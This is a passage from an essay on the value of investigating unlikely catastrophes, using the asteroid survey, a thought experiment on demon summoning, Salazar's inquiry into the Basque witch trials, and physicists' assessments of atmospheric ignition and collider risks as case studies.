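Neither figure includes the cost of deflecting an asteroid, but including it would barely change them. The chance that a kilometre-sized asteroid would hit within a century was about 1 in 7,000, so even a $100 billion deflection effort would add only about $14 million to the expected cost. The weakest assumption is that a warning would prevent half the deaths. If it prevented only one in a hundred, the actual survey would still have cost about $33,000 per life saved, far below the roughly $10 million that US government agencies commonly use as the value of preventing a death.

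### Why the search worked

Craters on the Moon and the Earth show how often large objects have hit, so the first estimates did not depend on intuition about what was plausible. Watson and Öpik got reasonably close to the modern figure without government money, and sceptics could recount the craters themselves.

The danger also comes from separate objects that astronomers can count. Each object they rule out as a threat removes a known share of the risk, and they can estimate how many remain undiscovered from how often they see known ones again. A search that finds nothing dangerous therefore lowers the numerical estimate of the risk. With most other dangers, investigators cannot measure how much they have failed to find.

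The decisive observations are also cheap, and they rely on a theory of motion that astronomers have tested for centuries. A few weeks of data can lower the probability that an asteroid will hit Earth from a few per cent to almost zero. In the previous section's terms, the evidence has a very large likelihood ratio and rarely leads to lasting errors.

Finally, a countermeasure was foreseeable, and most of the spending on it could wait until the search found a threatening object. The search could therefore be useful whether it found nothing on course to hit Earth, a small object in time to evacuate the area, or a large one in time to deflect it.

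These advantages limit what the case can prove about other dangers. In 1981, craters were already evidence that impacts were possible. The history shows that experts and officials can neglect a danger that has a known, low probability. It offers much weaker support for studying a danger whose mechanism is in doubt and which has no past events to count.

### What the search left unresolved

The severity of a large impact remains poorly understood. The National Research Council assumes in its calculation that any impact by an object more than 1.5 kilometres wide would cause a global catastrophe, but it acknowledges that nobody knows where the threshold lies or whether it is sharp. The effects may depend on the season and on whether the object hits land, sea or ice. Morrison (2005) attributes the uncertainty to how much dust would reach the upper atmosphere, how the world's farms would respond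 and, most of all, how society would respond. Because most of the 1,000 expected deaths a year came from impacts above the threshold, that estimate could be wrong by a wide margin.

The survey succeeded without settling how much damage an impact would do, because the damage no longer matters once astronomers know that an asteroid will miss. Investigators may be able to show that an event will not happen even if they cannot measure how bad it would be.

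Comets with orbits longer than 200 years made up less than about 1% of the original danger, according to the National Research Council, but they make up a growing share of the remaining danger and may account for most of it once astronomers have found most of the asteroids larger than 140 metres. Harris and colleagues note that astronomers typically discover comets that come from the edge of the solar system only about two years before their closest approach to the Sun, which is too late for a deflection mission. The hard-to-see dark comets in Barrett's model would add to the remaining danger.

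Small asteroids can also arrive undetected. In February 2013, one about 20 metres wide exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people. It came from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground could not detect it.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who accepted that impacts were a serious danger, raised a more troubling objection. Chapman reports that Sagan and his colleague Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a "madman" could use deflection technology to steer a harmless asteroid into the Earth. Sagan wondered whether scientists should look for asteroids at all, given how military planners might respond if they found one. The worry was plausible at the time because Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, was arguing for practice runs in which a bomb would push a real asteroid.

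This argument is strong because the natural risk is low. If a kilometre-sized asteroid has a 1 in 7,000 chance of hitting in a century, then a technology that could prevent every such impact does more harm than good if the chance of someone using it to cause one exceeds 1 in 7,000. Once a survey has ruled out impacts by 85% of the asteroids, that threshold falls to about 1 in 44,000. However, steering an asteroid into the Earth would take a major space programme and years of precise pushing, and the astronomers who track asteroids would have a good chance of noticing. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to build large deflection systems before anyone needs them. It is a weaker reason not to search, because a catalogue of orbits cannot deflect an asteroid, although it would help an attacker choose one.

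A deflection attempted in good faith could also cause conflict. Morrison's 2005 article describes a hypothetical asteroid heading for one country. As a spacecraft slowly pushes it, the predicted point of impact moves across other countries that were not in danger before. If the mission fails halfway, the asteroid hits one of them instead.

The science writer Oliver Morton makes the opposite complaint to the 1980s reformers'. He argues that the effort continued after the risk had become negligible. Harris's own numbers support him. In a commentary reprinted in Morrison's newsletter, Harris compared the remaining risk to the risk of dying in a fireworks accident, called it negligible beside the other risks of life, and said that each further reduction costs steeply more. The National Research Council's figure for expected deaths from asteroids is 91 a year, compared with 36,000 from earthquakes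 and a million from malaria.

A risk can be negligible beside others and still be cheap to reduce, so the case for another survey depends on its cost as well as the number of deaths. In a 2005 article, Morrison estimated that searching for smaller asteroids would cost at least ten times as much as the first survey and address a danger at least ten times smaller, making it at least a hundred times less cost-effective. If the first survey cost roughly $670 per life saved, the next would cost $67,000 or more. That would still pass an ordinary American cost-benefit test, but not if the money could otherwise go to the best malaria programmes, which save a life for several thousand dollars. Morton's criticism is therefore strongest as a point about priorities. It also applies to any successful investigation, because further searching becomes less valuable as the search succeeds, while the people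 and institutions doing it still have reasons to continue.

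## Demon summoning: a thought experiment and a real inquiry

Astronomers who worried about asteroids could cite craters as evidence, but there is no comparable evidence for demons, and few scientists would spend even an hour studying the danger that someone might summon an army of them. After a conference on existential risks (risks of human extinction or something nearly as bad) in December 2016, the magazine *Wired* mentioned that Anders Sandberg had talked about this danger. In *My adventures in demonology*, he explains that he does not think demons are a threat. He asks what entitles anyone to dismiss a danger without studying it, and finds gaps in the obvious answers.

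Four centuries earlier, the Spanish inquisitor Alonso de Salazar Frías had to investigate whether witches were really meeting the devil at night, a danger that thousands of people took seriously. He spent almost eight months travelling through the Basque Country to find out.

### A probability of zero and a probability close to zero

Sandberg thinks atheists and modern Christians may dismiss demons by giving them a probability of zero. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, so people who started there would have to go on disbelieving even if they saw an army of demons. Statisticians call the advice to avoid such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650 begging its leaders to think it possible that they were mistaken. The rule allows a probability of zero only for logical impossibilities, and demons are not logically impossible.

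The sceptic must therefore assign demon summoning a tiny positive probability, which Sandberg writes as ε. If ε is 1 in a trillion, even a perfect study of demon summoning would be worth about $50, given the loss and costs in the first section's worked example. Cromwell's rule requires the sceptic to take evidence of a demon army seriously if it appears, but it does not require anyone to search for that evidence.

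### Moving one per cent of the way towards the believers

Many people do believe that demons are real and dangerous. Sandberg argues that this should affect the sceptic at least a little, because the believers could be right and might know something the sceptic does not. Suppose the sceptic moves 1% of the way from ε towards the believers, who are nearly certain. The new probability is

0.99 × ε + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%

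This small concession multiplies the probability by ten billion. At 1%, the danger would be five times the worked example's action threshold of 1 in 500. Sandberg concludes that the sceptic should make at least some effort to check. By the same reasoning, the sceptic would also have to check the next New Age theory and the next conspiracy theory.

The arithmetic is correct, but the concession is much larger than it sounds. A sceptic who moves 1% of the way like this accepts a 1% chance that the believers are right. To get from 1 in a trillion to 1% by Bayes' rule, the sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten billion. The evidence here is that many people believe in demons, so their belief would have to be ten billion times more probable if demons existed than if they didn't. It isn't, because people often believe in things that do not exist. Suppose the belief had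 a 90% chance of becoming widespread if demons were real and a 30% chance if they were not. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the sceptic should move from 1 in a trillion to 3 in a trillion.

The result also depends on how the sceptic averages the two opinions. Sandberg averages the probabilities. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead, with the same 1% weight on the believers, gives about 1.4 in a trillion if the believers are 99% sure. Both are recognised ways of combining opinions, and here their answers differ by a factor of several billion.

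The number of believers matters less than how they came to believe. If each believer had reached the conclusion independently, and was only twice as likely to reach it if demons were real than if they weren't, 34 believers would raise a prior probability of 1 in a trillion to more than 1%. But most believers learned about demons from parents, preachers and neighbours who had learned the same way, so a million people repeating one tradition provide little more evidence than the people who started it.

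Similar beliefs in distant places look more like independent confirmation. Henningsen, a Danish folklorist who has studied the Spanish witch trials for decades, finds on three continents the idea that witches turn into animals and fly to night-time feasts. People in Europe, Asia and Africa have also believed that a witch leaves a false body in bed while she is away. Such a specific resemblance needs an explanation, but real witches are only one possibility. The stories may be old enough to have spread between continents, and similar beliefs could also arise separately, because people everywhere have nightmares and wonder who caused their misfortunes.

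Assigning a 1% probability to every confident group's beliefs also leads to a contradiction. If more than a hundred groups hold beliefs that rule each other out, the probabilities add up to more than 100%. Many traditions agree that harmful spirits of some kind exist, but they contradict one another about much else, which shows that confident supernatural belief is often mistaken.

### When believers are epistemic peers

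Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. In a standard example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has a reason to trust her own arithmetic more, so both should become much less confident. But an answer can be so implausible that it gives others reason to doubt the person who gave it. If the second friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first could reasonably conclude that her friend had made a mistake.

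Sceptics treat belief in demons like the $450 answer. Believers can treat the sceptics' disbelief the same way, and neither side has a bill to check. Sandberg describes this stalemate, in which each side accuses the other of starting from a strong prior and interpreting everything to fit it. He thinks people who are only comparing priors, with no evidence for them, should move towards each other's views.

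Sandberg considers one way for the sceptic to keep their estimate unchanged despite the believers' disagreement, which is to put the chance that the believers are right at only ε. He finds this too bold, since people who are that certain that a common belief is wrong ought to have better evidence. His objection works against a sceptic who simply declares the believers unreliable, but less well against one who argues that the belief would be common whether or not demons existed, because historians and psychologists can check that claim about where the belief comes from.

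Sandberg adds that believers should also take a small step towards the unbelievers and consider dangers they expected God to prevent, such as nuclear war. He suspects they would find this more annoying than unbelievers find thinking about demons.

### Explaining the belief as a bias

Emlyn O'Regan, a reader of Sandberg's post, suggested that ideas like demon summoning could be products of cognitive biases, or systematic errors in thinking. If so, the believers are not the sceptic's peers, and the sceptic need not move towards their view. Sandberg accepts that we often reason like this. We call the police if someone tries to blow up a building with a bomb, but may watch with amusement if they try to do it with a curse.

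A bias explanation makes the belief likely even in a world without demons, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 and the sceptic returns to the original prior. It does not push the probability any lower, because a belief with a bad origin can still be true. Journalists in the 1990s had good reasons to suspect the motives of weapons scientists who warned about asteroids, but craters showed that asteroids had hit the Earth before.

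Sandberg also doubts that people are good at diagnosing bias in others. He has seen many people "debunk" ideas in physics and engineering by psychoanalysing the people who hold them, without looking at the ideas' factual content. And anyone who calls other people's reasoning unreliable must admit that human reasoning in general is unreliable, including the reasoning behind the diagnosis.

Suppose the sceptic is 99% sure that the belief in demons is just a bias, but would give demons a probability of 10% if that diagnosis were wrong. The total probability is then at least 0.1%, however small ε is. To get below 1 in a million, the sceptic would need to be wrong in no more than 1 in 100,000 such diagnoses, and nobody has a record that good. O'Regan proposed putting all the ideas that come from the structure of the human brain into one bundle and giving the bundle a single ε. Sandberg replies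 that this has the same problem, because any doubt about whether an idea belongs in the bundle gives it a share of a larger probability.

So the sceptic can't rely on psychology alone. The better arguments come from looking at what demon summoning is supposed to do.

### Why Sandberg expects a quick dismissal

Sandberg's 1% is the probability that demons are real and threatening. The catastrophe also requires that humans can summon them and that doing so could end the world. Sandberg points out that few religious people believe this. In most religions, God or fate decides when the world ends, and a demonologist cannot make it happen early. Someone who defers to believers about demons must therefore also accept that most of them agree with the sceptic that summoning demons could not end the world.

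If demon summoning worked, we would also expect some summonings too minor to destroy the world. These would leave witnesses, and now and then one should be caught on camera, but nobody has recorded one. The lack of recordings is better evidence against demon summoning than the world's survival is, because nobody would be left to notice if demons had destroyed the world.

Practitioners might answer that magic is subtle and works through convenient coincidences. Sandberg would want statistics showing that the coincidences happen too often to be chance. The answer also weakens the case for a catastrophic risk, because magic that can only arrange coincidences is unlikely to cause an apocalypse.

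Sandberg gives no figures for these steps, but invented ones show how fast the probability can fall. Suppose the sceptic makes the full concession and starts at 1%. If there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that humans could end the world by summoning demons, even if demons are real and threatening, the probability falls to 1 in 100,000. If there is also only a 1 in 1,000 chance that nobody would have recorded a convincing case by now if summoning worked, it falls to about 1 in 100 million. At that level, a perfect study would be worth around $500,000 in the worked example, and a real one would be worth nothing unless it could produce evidence with a likelihood ratio above 200,000.

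O'Regan also suggested that ideas with no link to new technology could wait, since we have no reason to expect the danger to arrive soon. Sandberg thinks this argument is weaker than it looks. Medieval methods of summoning might have failed where computer-aided ones would succeed, or the stars might rarely be in the right position. He accepts that past failures are stronger evidence in traditions that do not expect magical knowledge to grow.

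Checking all this takes an afternoon. The investigator reads what believers claim, works out what else would be true if they were right, and asks whether anyone has observed it. A research programme would pay people to produce new evidence, for example by watching would-be summoners at work, and would make sense only if the reading turned up something the sceptic could not explain. A prior of 1 in a trillion may not justify even an afternoon's work, but the afternoon is easily worth spending for someone who is unsure whether the right figure is 1 in a trillion or 1%.

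An afternoon is little time to spend on one strange idea, but the supply of such ideas is endless. Checking 100,000 of them at a day each would take one person about 450 working years, which is why Sandberg goes on to discuss cut-offs and ways of ranking odd risks.

### The Basque witch panic

In the early seventeenth century, belief in the devil's power was respectable, and people could be burned at the stake because of a claim about witches. A witch panic began on the French side of the Pyrenees, where nobles and town officials accused one another of witchcraft during local power struggles. The king's judge Pierre de Lancre spent the summer of 1609 there with authority to torture suspects and pass summary death sentences. Henningsen (2020), in *Enciclopedia de la brujería*, finds that de Lancre's own book accounts for eleven burnings, while Salazar later put the number above eighty.

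In December 1608 a young woman who had been living in France returned to the Spanish village of Zugarramurdi. She said she had been a witch and had seen some of her neighbours at an *aquelarre*, a night-time gathering where witches worshipped the devil. Under pressure from other villagers, several of the people she named confessed in church and asked for forgiveness, and the village took them back. Henningsen thinks the affair would have ended there if nobody had told the Inquisition, the Church court that prosecuted heresy.

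The Inquisition's tribunal at Logroño arrested the suspects and sent the first four case records to the Suprema, its governing council in Madrid. The council replied in March 1609 with fourteen questions, several of which Henningsen (2020) quotes from the archives in *Los documentos de Alonso de Salazar Frías*. Did the witches hear clocks, bells, dogs or cocks on the way to the gathering? Did people sleeping in the same room notice that they were gone? How far did they travel, how long did it take, and whom did they meet? These were good questions because outsiders could have confirmed or contradicted the answers. But the inquisitors asked only their prisoners, and concluded from their answers that the gatherings were real.

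In November 1610 the tribunal announced its sentences at a ceremony in front of about 30,000 people. Of the 31 people it had tried for witchcraft, 13 had already died in prison. It sent 11 to the stake, six of them alive and five as effigies with their remains.

### Trials that could only confirm

The tribunal burned six people alive, all of whom had denied being witches, and spared the ten surviving prisoners who had confessed. An innocent prisoner who wanted to live therefore had the same reason to confess as a guilty one. A jailer overheard one prisoner, María Chipía, tell her niece that she could not confess because she was not a witch. The niece answered that María would never get out unless she confessed, even if it was a lie, and that she herself had done so. If the innocent are as likely to confess as the guilty, a confession has a likelihood ratio of 1.

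The tribunal treated denial as stubbornness, so no answer could help a prisoner. People also explained away other facts that might have counted against the charges. In the village of Aranaz, children accused a shepherd of carrying them to the gatherings at night. After the authorities imprisoned him, the children still dreamed of being carried off, and they blamed a 60-year-old woman. When she was arrested too, they named someone else. Ortiz (2023), reviewing Lu Ann Homza's history of the witch-hunt, *Village Infernos and Witches' Advocates*, reports that people even interpreted deaths in prison as the devil's work, meant to stop his followers from making peace with the Church.

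The written records hid many of the contradictions. One prisoner said he had seen the three inquisitors at a witches' gathering with three women, and later changed this to three figures that looked like the inquisitors. Henningsen reports Salazar's complaint that the tribunal wrote down only the final version of such statements and left out its promises of freedom to prisoners who confessed. The conversation that the jailer overheard did not go into the record either. Chloé Roberts (2023), in another review of *Village Infernos and Witches’ Advocates*, says Homza found that notaries commonly failed to record crucial information. The courts also had no legal way to stop children from making more accusations.

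The inquisitors thought the sect was real largely because the confessions agreed so closely. If agreement is evidence for the sect, probability theory requires that disagreement be evidence against it. Suppose matching confessions have a probability of 80% if the sect is real and 40% even if it is not, because frightened people who have heard the same sermons will tell similar stories. Matching confessions then have a likelihood ratio of 2. Conflicting confessions have probabilities of 20% and 60%, so their likelihood ratio is one third.

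More investigation of this kind only produced more suspects. In the summer of 1609 the inquisitor Juan de Valle Alvarado set out for the border villages, with instructions from the Suprema to find concrete proof. He came back with evidence against 280 people. One servant, María Martín de Legara, had named 66 neighbours and acquaintances. She later told Salazar that her whole confession was false and that her employer, the parish priest of Lesaca, had threatened her and made her rehearse it.

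### How Salazar checked the confessions

Salazar was a lawyer who joined the tribunal as its most junior member in June 1609, after the first arrests. A year later he cast the only vote against condemning the prisoners who denied the charges. He wanted the court to question them under torture instead. This was their one chance of survival, because a prisoner who did not confess under torture could escape the stake, as two clergymen did. Salazar had also noticed that none of the confessed witches could say whether they had gone to the gatherings in their bodies or in their dreams. He argued that if they could be wrong about that, they could also be wrong about whom they had seen there.

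By March 1611 the Inquisition had the names of 1,946 people who had confessed or were under suspicion. The Inquisitor General offered an amnesty, and the Suprema told Salazar to take it to the villages and find out how much of the story was true. He left Logroño on 22 May 1611 and returned on 10 January 1612. He and his staff dealt with 1,802 cases, of which 1,384 concerned girls under 12 and boys under 14. In 81 cases, people withdrew earlier confessions.

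Salazar looked for claims that someone other than a confessed witch could check.

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Witches gathered at known places near nine villages. | Salazar questioned 36 confessed witches one at a time, asking them to show where the devil sat, where the cauldron stood and where people danced. | The accounts agreed in two villages and conflicted in seven. |
| Twenty-two jars contained magic ointments, powders and poisons. | Physicians and apothecaries examined the contents and tried them on animals, and an old woman swallowed some. | The contents were harmless, and the owners admitted making them up to satisfy their persecutors. |
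| The devil took three toes from a woman's foot when she became a witch. | Salazar asked the people she lived with. | The toes had been missing since her childhood. |
| The devil's followers carried a girl of 17 out of church during a sermon. | Salazar asked whether anyone had noticed. | Nobody had seen her leave, although she had not heard a word of the sermon. |
| A great gathering took place at San Esteban on a particular night. | Two of Salazar's secretaries happened to be at the spot. | They saw nothing. |

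The test of the meeting places shows how far such evidence can shift a belief. Suppose that four people who had really attended the same gathering would agree about the details 80% of the time, and that four people who had dreamed or invented it would agree 20% of the time. Two agreements and seven conflicts would then be 1,024 times as likely if the gatherings were imaginary as if they were real. Someone who had been 95% sure that the gatherings were real should have become about 98% sure that they were not. Salazar thought that in the two villages where the accounts agreed, word of the test had got out and the witnesses had settled their story in advance. He did not need this explanation, which could look like the kind of excuse his colleagues made, because the calculation already counts both agreements in favour of the gatherings.

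He reported in March 1612 that he had found no proof, or even the slightest indication, that a single act of witchcraft had taken place. He did not conclude that witchcraft was impossible. He argued that judges should not believe in it just because witches said so, and should convict nobody without outside evidence that would convince anyone who heard it.

Historians can now check only some of the documents behind his conclusion. According to Henningsen, seven of the eight volumes of case records have disappeared, including the one with the records of the experiments with the meeting places and the jars. The surviving volume holds 80 of the withdrawn confessions. With that volume and a single case from another, historians can verify 45 of the report's 400 or so references. The surviving volume supports him well on threats and violence. For the experiments, readers have to rely on his own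 account, but he read it aloud to two hostile colleagues before he sent it, and they later had the originals to search for errors.

Culpepper (2023), reviewing *Village Infernos and Witches' Advocates*, notes that Homza also finds contradictions in Salazar, who never fully abandoned the assumptions that came with his office. This makes the case more useful, because Salazar began as a member of the tribunal that ran the trials and reached his conclusion without first giving up his belief in the devil. Menaldi, another reviewer of the book, observes that Salazar shows an inquisitor could change his mind.

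### His colleagues' reply and the new rules

The other two inquisitors, Valle and Alonso Becerra, spent about a year and a half studying Salazar's documents and rejected his findings. They argued that witchcraft is a secret crime, so judges should require less proof of it. They also stressed the devil's cunning and said that the devil had blinded Salazar into defending his witches. Salazar replied that the evidence was doubtful even by a lower standard, because he had found nobody who knew the facts that were supposed to be common knowledge.

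A lower standard of proof can be reasonable for a crime that leaves few traces. But it can only excuse missing evidence, and Salazar had found contrary evidence, including fake ointments and conflicting accounts of the same place. His colleagues could explain these as tricks by the devil. But if the devil can arrange any result, every result is about as likely whether or not the witches are real, so the matching confessions that had impressed the tribunal also lose their value as evidence.

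The Suprema sided with Salazar and on 29 August 1614 sent out new instructions, whose 32 articles closely followed his proposals. Officials had to look for outside evidence that gatherings, murders and damage to crops had actually happened. They also had to record any violence used to obtain a statement, and to accept retractions without punishing people for them. The council suspended all open cases and lifted the legal disgrace from the families of those condemned in 1610. The instructions left out Salazar's proposals to remove witches from the list of sins that priests read out every year and to put three local officials on trial for abusing their positions.

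Much of this was old policy. Henningsen describes rules from 1526 that forbade officials to arrest people solely because other witches had accused them, and told them to ask the rest of the household whether the suspect had been out at night. The tribunal did not follow these rules in 1609.

### What the inquiry was worth

The witch-hunters were already far above their action threshold, so an inquiry could help them only by preventing needless countermeasures, including the killing of innocent people. Suppose officials planned to burn 100 people as members of a sect they were 95% sure existed. By their own estimate, there was a 5% chance that all 100 were innocent, so a perfect inquiry would save five innocent lives on average. That would justify sending one inquisitor on an eight-month journey.

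A sceptic should have valued the inquiry even more highly. Someone who was almost certain that there were no witches would expect all 100 victims to be innocent. If the findings had an even chance of stopping the executions, this sceptic would expect the inquiry to save about 50 lives, even though the sceptic would learn little from it and would never have burned anyone. An investigation can therefore be valuable to the people who are surest that a belief is false, if others are about to do something terrible because of it. A low prior justifies refusing to investigate only when the people with power to act share it.

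The benefit of an inquiry depends on whether anyone will listen. Salazar's was worth nothing to Becerra and Valle, because they had an explanation for every possible result. The Suprema was more open, but it already had doubts, and it is hard to say how much his report added to them. In March 1611, before Salazar set out, the bishop of Pamplona had written to the Inquisitor General that most of the affair was invention, delusion and slander. He asked how so many people could have been witches for so many years without anyone suspecting it until the trials began in France. By July the Suprema had told the tribunal to accept retractions and to stop making arrests while Salazar was travelling. The bishop's question was the sort of quick check that Sandberg recommends, and it pointed to the right answer without any experiments. But Salazar's thousands of pages gave the Suprema grounds for overruling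 two senior inquisitors who had spent years on the case.

The investigations also did harm. In several border villages nobody came forward until priests, at Valle's request, described the witches' rituals from the pulpit. Salazar noticed that his own visit was having a similar effect. In one valley where there had been no sign of witchcraft, boys began to confess within eight days of the amnesty's announcement. Good's theorem assumes that investigating something does not change it, and here it did. Salazar recommended that the Suprema keep silent, with no further amnesty or publicity. In June 1613, more than a year before the new rules appeared, a local official reported that people were sleeping peacefully again.

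Henningsen credits the rules with ending witch burning in Spain about a hundred years earlier than in the rest of Europe. That is true of the Inquisition, but other courts did not have to follow the rules. In 1621 local authorities at Pancorbo, in northern Spain, burned four women and a man for witchcraft, and secular courts in Catalonia executed hundreds of people in the years after Salazar's report.

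## Physics experiments feared to destroy the world

Physicists have had to consider several times whether one of their experiments might destroy the planet. Unlike Sandberg on demons or Salazar on witches, they could calculate an answer from theories that other experiments had already tested. But when they calculate a probability of one in a billion, a mistake in the calculation may be far more likely than the catastrophe.

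### An article that told readers not to worry

People worried about nuclear explosions long before anyone could cause one. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the Earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a suitable detonator. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, record that eminent scientists dismissed such fears over the following decades. Francis Aston, who measured the masses of atoms, mentioned in 1922 that all the water on Earth might detonate at once, but thought the possibility "too remote to be considered seriously". Robert Millikan was convinced that the creator had made the world foolproof. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a friend that if such a thing were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet".

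Millikan and Rutherford both had evidence. Millikan relied on Aston's measurements, which showed that the elements able to release energy by breaking apart make up less than 1% of all matter. Badash and colleagues point out that even 1% of the Earth's crust is a very large amount, and that Millikan ignored the energy light nuclei release when they fuse. Rutherford argued that lightning, volcanoes and natural radioactivity had never made the planet explode, so similar conditions were unlikely to do so in future. But his argument does not cover conditions that have never occurred naturally, which a laboratory can create.

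At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which may split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Newspaper writers wondered whether the samples at Columbia University might blow up New York. Harrington (1940) reassured readers of *Scientific American* in *Don’t Worry—It Can’t Happen* by describing a French experiment. Frédéric Joliot and his colleagues had put uranium in a tank of water with a source of neutrons. The neutrons split some nuclei, but each generation of fissions was smaller than the last, and the reaction died out. The French team warned that this might be true only of its own apparatus. Harrington passed on the warning, but added that most scientists thought the result very likely held in general.

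The mistake was to generalise from one tank. Whether a chain reaction dies out depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.8, 1,000 initial fissions lead to 5,000 in total before the reaction stops. If k is 1.05, the hundredth generation is about 130 times as large as the first. Joliot's tank showed that k was below 1 for uranium in ordinary water. Water slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, but it also absorbs too many of them. Heavy water and pure graphite slow neutrons while absorbing fewer. A chain reaction in nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium doesn't need slow neutrons, because fast neutrons split both materials readily. According to the US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, physicists at Columbia had concluded by June 1940 that uranium and graphite would probably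 give the easiest chain reaction.

In *Don't Worry*, a blog post about the article, Sandberg says a negative result like Joliot's supports a claim of safety when nobody can change the conditions, when the result extends smoothly to other conditions, or when the danger depends on something the result shows to be impossible. Nuclear engineers could change the conditions, and Joliot's result did not extend to graphite or plutonium.

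The article was therefore not a refusal to investigate. Harrington reported a real experiment but read too much into it. Some physicists also underestimated the danger. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* reports that Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant about 10%. When the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep the research secret, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Since 10% is fifty times the action threshold in the first section's worked example, Szilard could have accepted Fermi's estimate and still been right to insist on precautions.

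### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb, and Edward Teller asked what its heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the bomb made enough of them fuse, the energy might heat the surrounding air until more nuclei fused, and the reaction could spread around the world.

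Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, described what followed in a 1991 interview with Horgan, reported in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the laboratory's director, was alarmed and travelled to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to fuse and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes him as saying that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". His prior was therefore extremely low, but he still did the calculation, which took him very little effort.

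At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who produced a more detailed analysis. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set it out in a secret report in 1946. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the calculation, which compares two rates:

- **Energy produced.** When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments fly apart and share their energy with nearby nuclei, which keeps the air hot.
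- **Energy lost.** The hot nuclei also heat the electrons around them. Fast electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and because air is transparent to these X-rays, the energy escapes.

The fire can spread only if the air produces energy faster than it loses it. The "safety factor" is the rate of loss divided by the rate of production. If this factor stays above 1 at every temperature, the fire goes out.

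Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse and release the largest energy possible, 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

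A factor of 1.6 is a small margin, because if the physicists had overestimated the losses by more than 60%, and their other assumptions had been right, air at that temperature could have gone on burning. But no bomb they were considering could have heated enough air to that temperature. The heated region had to be roughly 60 metres in radius to contain the fast fragments. By the report's figures, heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air, and the physicists thought that at most 1% would. In the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, about one kilogram underwent fission. In a larger fire, the X-rays would also take more energy from the electrons before escaping, which would cool the air further.

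Joliot had tested one arrangement of uranium, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues considered every temperature and, wherever they were uncertain, chose the assumption most favourable to ignition. Their result was therefore much harder for a new invention to overturn.

The 1946 Los Alamos report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nitrogen fusion reaction to spread through the air, but acknowledged a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. It warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

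Experimental evidence came after the bombs, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure how readily nitrogen and other nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than the 1946 report had assumed, and that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees. In the 1970s the Livermore weapons laboratory re-examined the question for the US government and found ignition "completely impossible".

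### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure, about three in a million, was probably never calculated. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 report of an interview with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been higher than that, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

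Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. *Nautilus* doubts that the interview took place as Buck described it, because many of the quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) points out that nothing in the 1946 report supports a figure of three in a million. But Compton never corrected Buck, and Kent infers that he probably did give her that figure and considered it roughly the most risk he could accept.

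About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war was causing on an average day. By that measure, which ignores future generations, Compton's limit was not reckless. The limit also meant that a study could change the decision, because Compton would have stopped if the calculation had put the risk at one in a thousand.

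### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

Particle colliders accelerate beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), newspapers asked whether it might destroy the Earth. The question came up again over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a larger machine that the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg describe three proposed catastrophes.

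The first involves strange matter, a hypothetical substance containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A small lump of it is called a strangelet. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged strangelets would have to exist, and the collider would have to be able to make them. A strangelet would then have to survive slowing down in ordinary matter, and attract and convert nuclei until it had consumed the planet. Kent notes that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing. He thinks the last two would be plausible if those three held.

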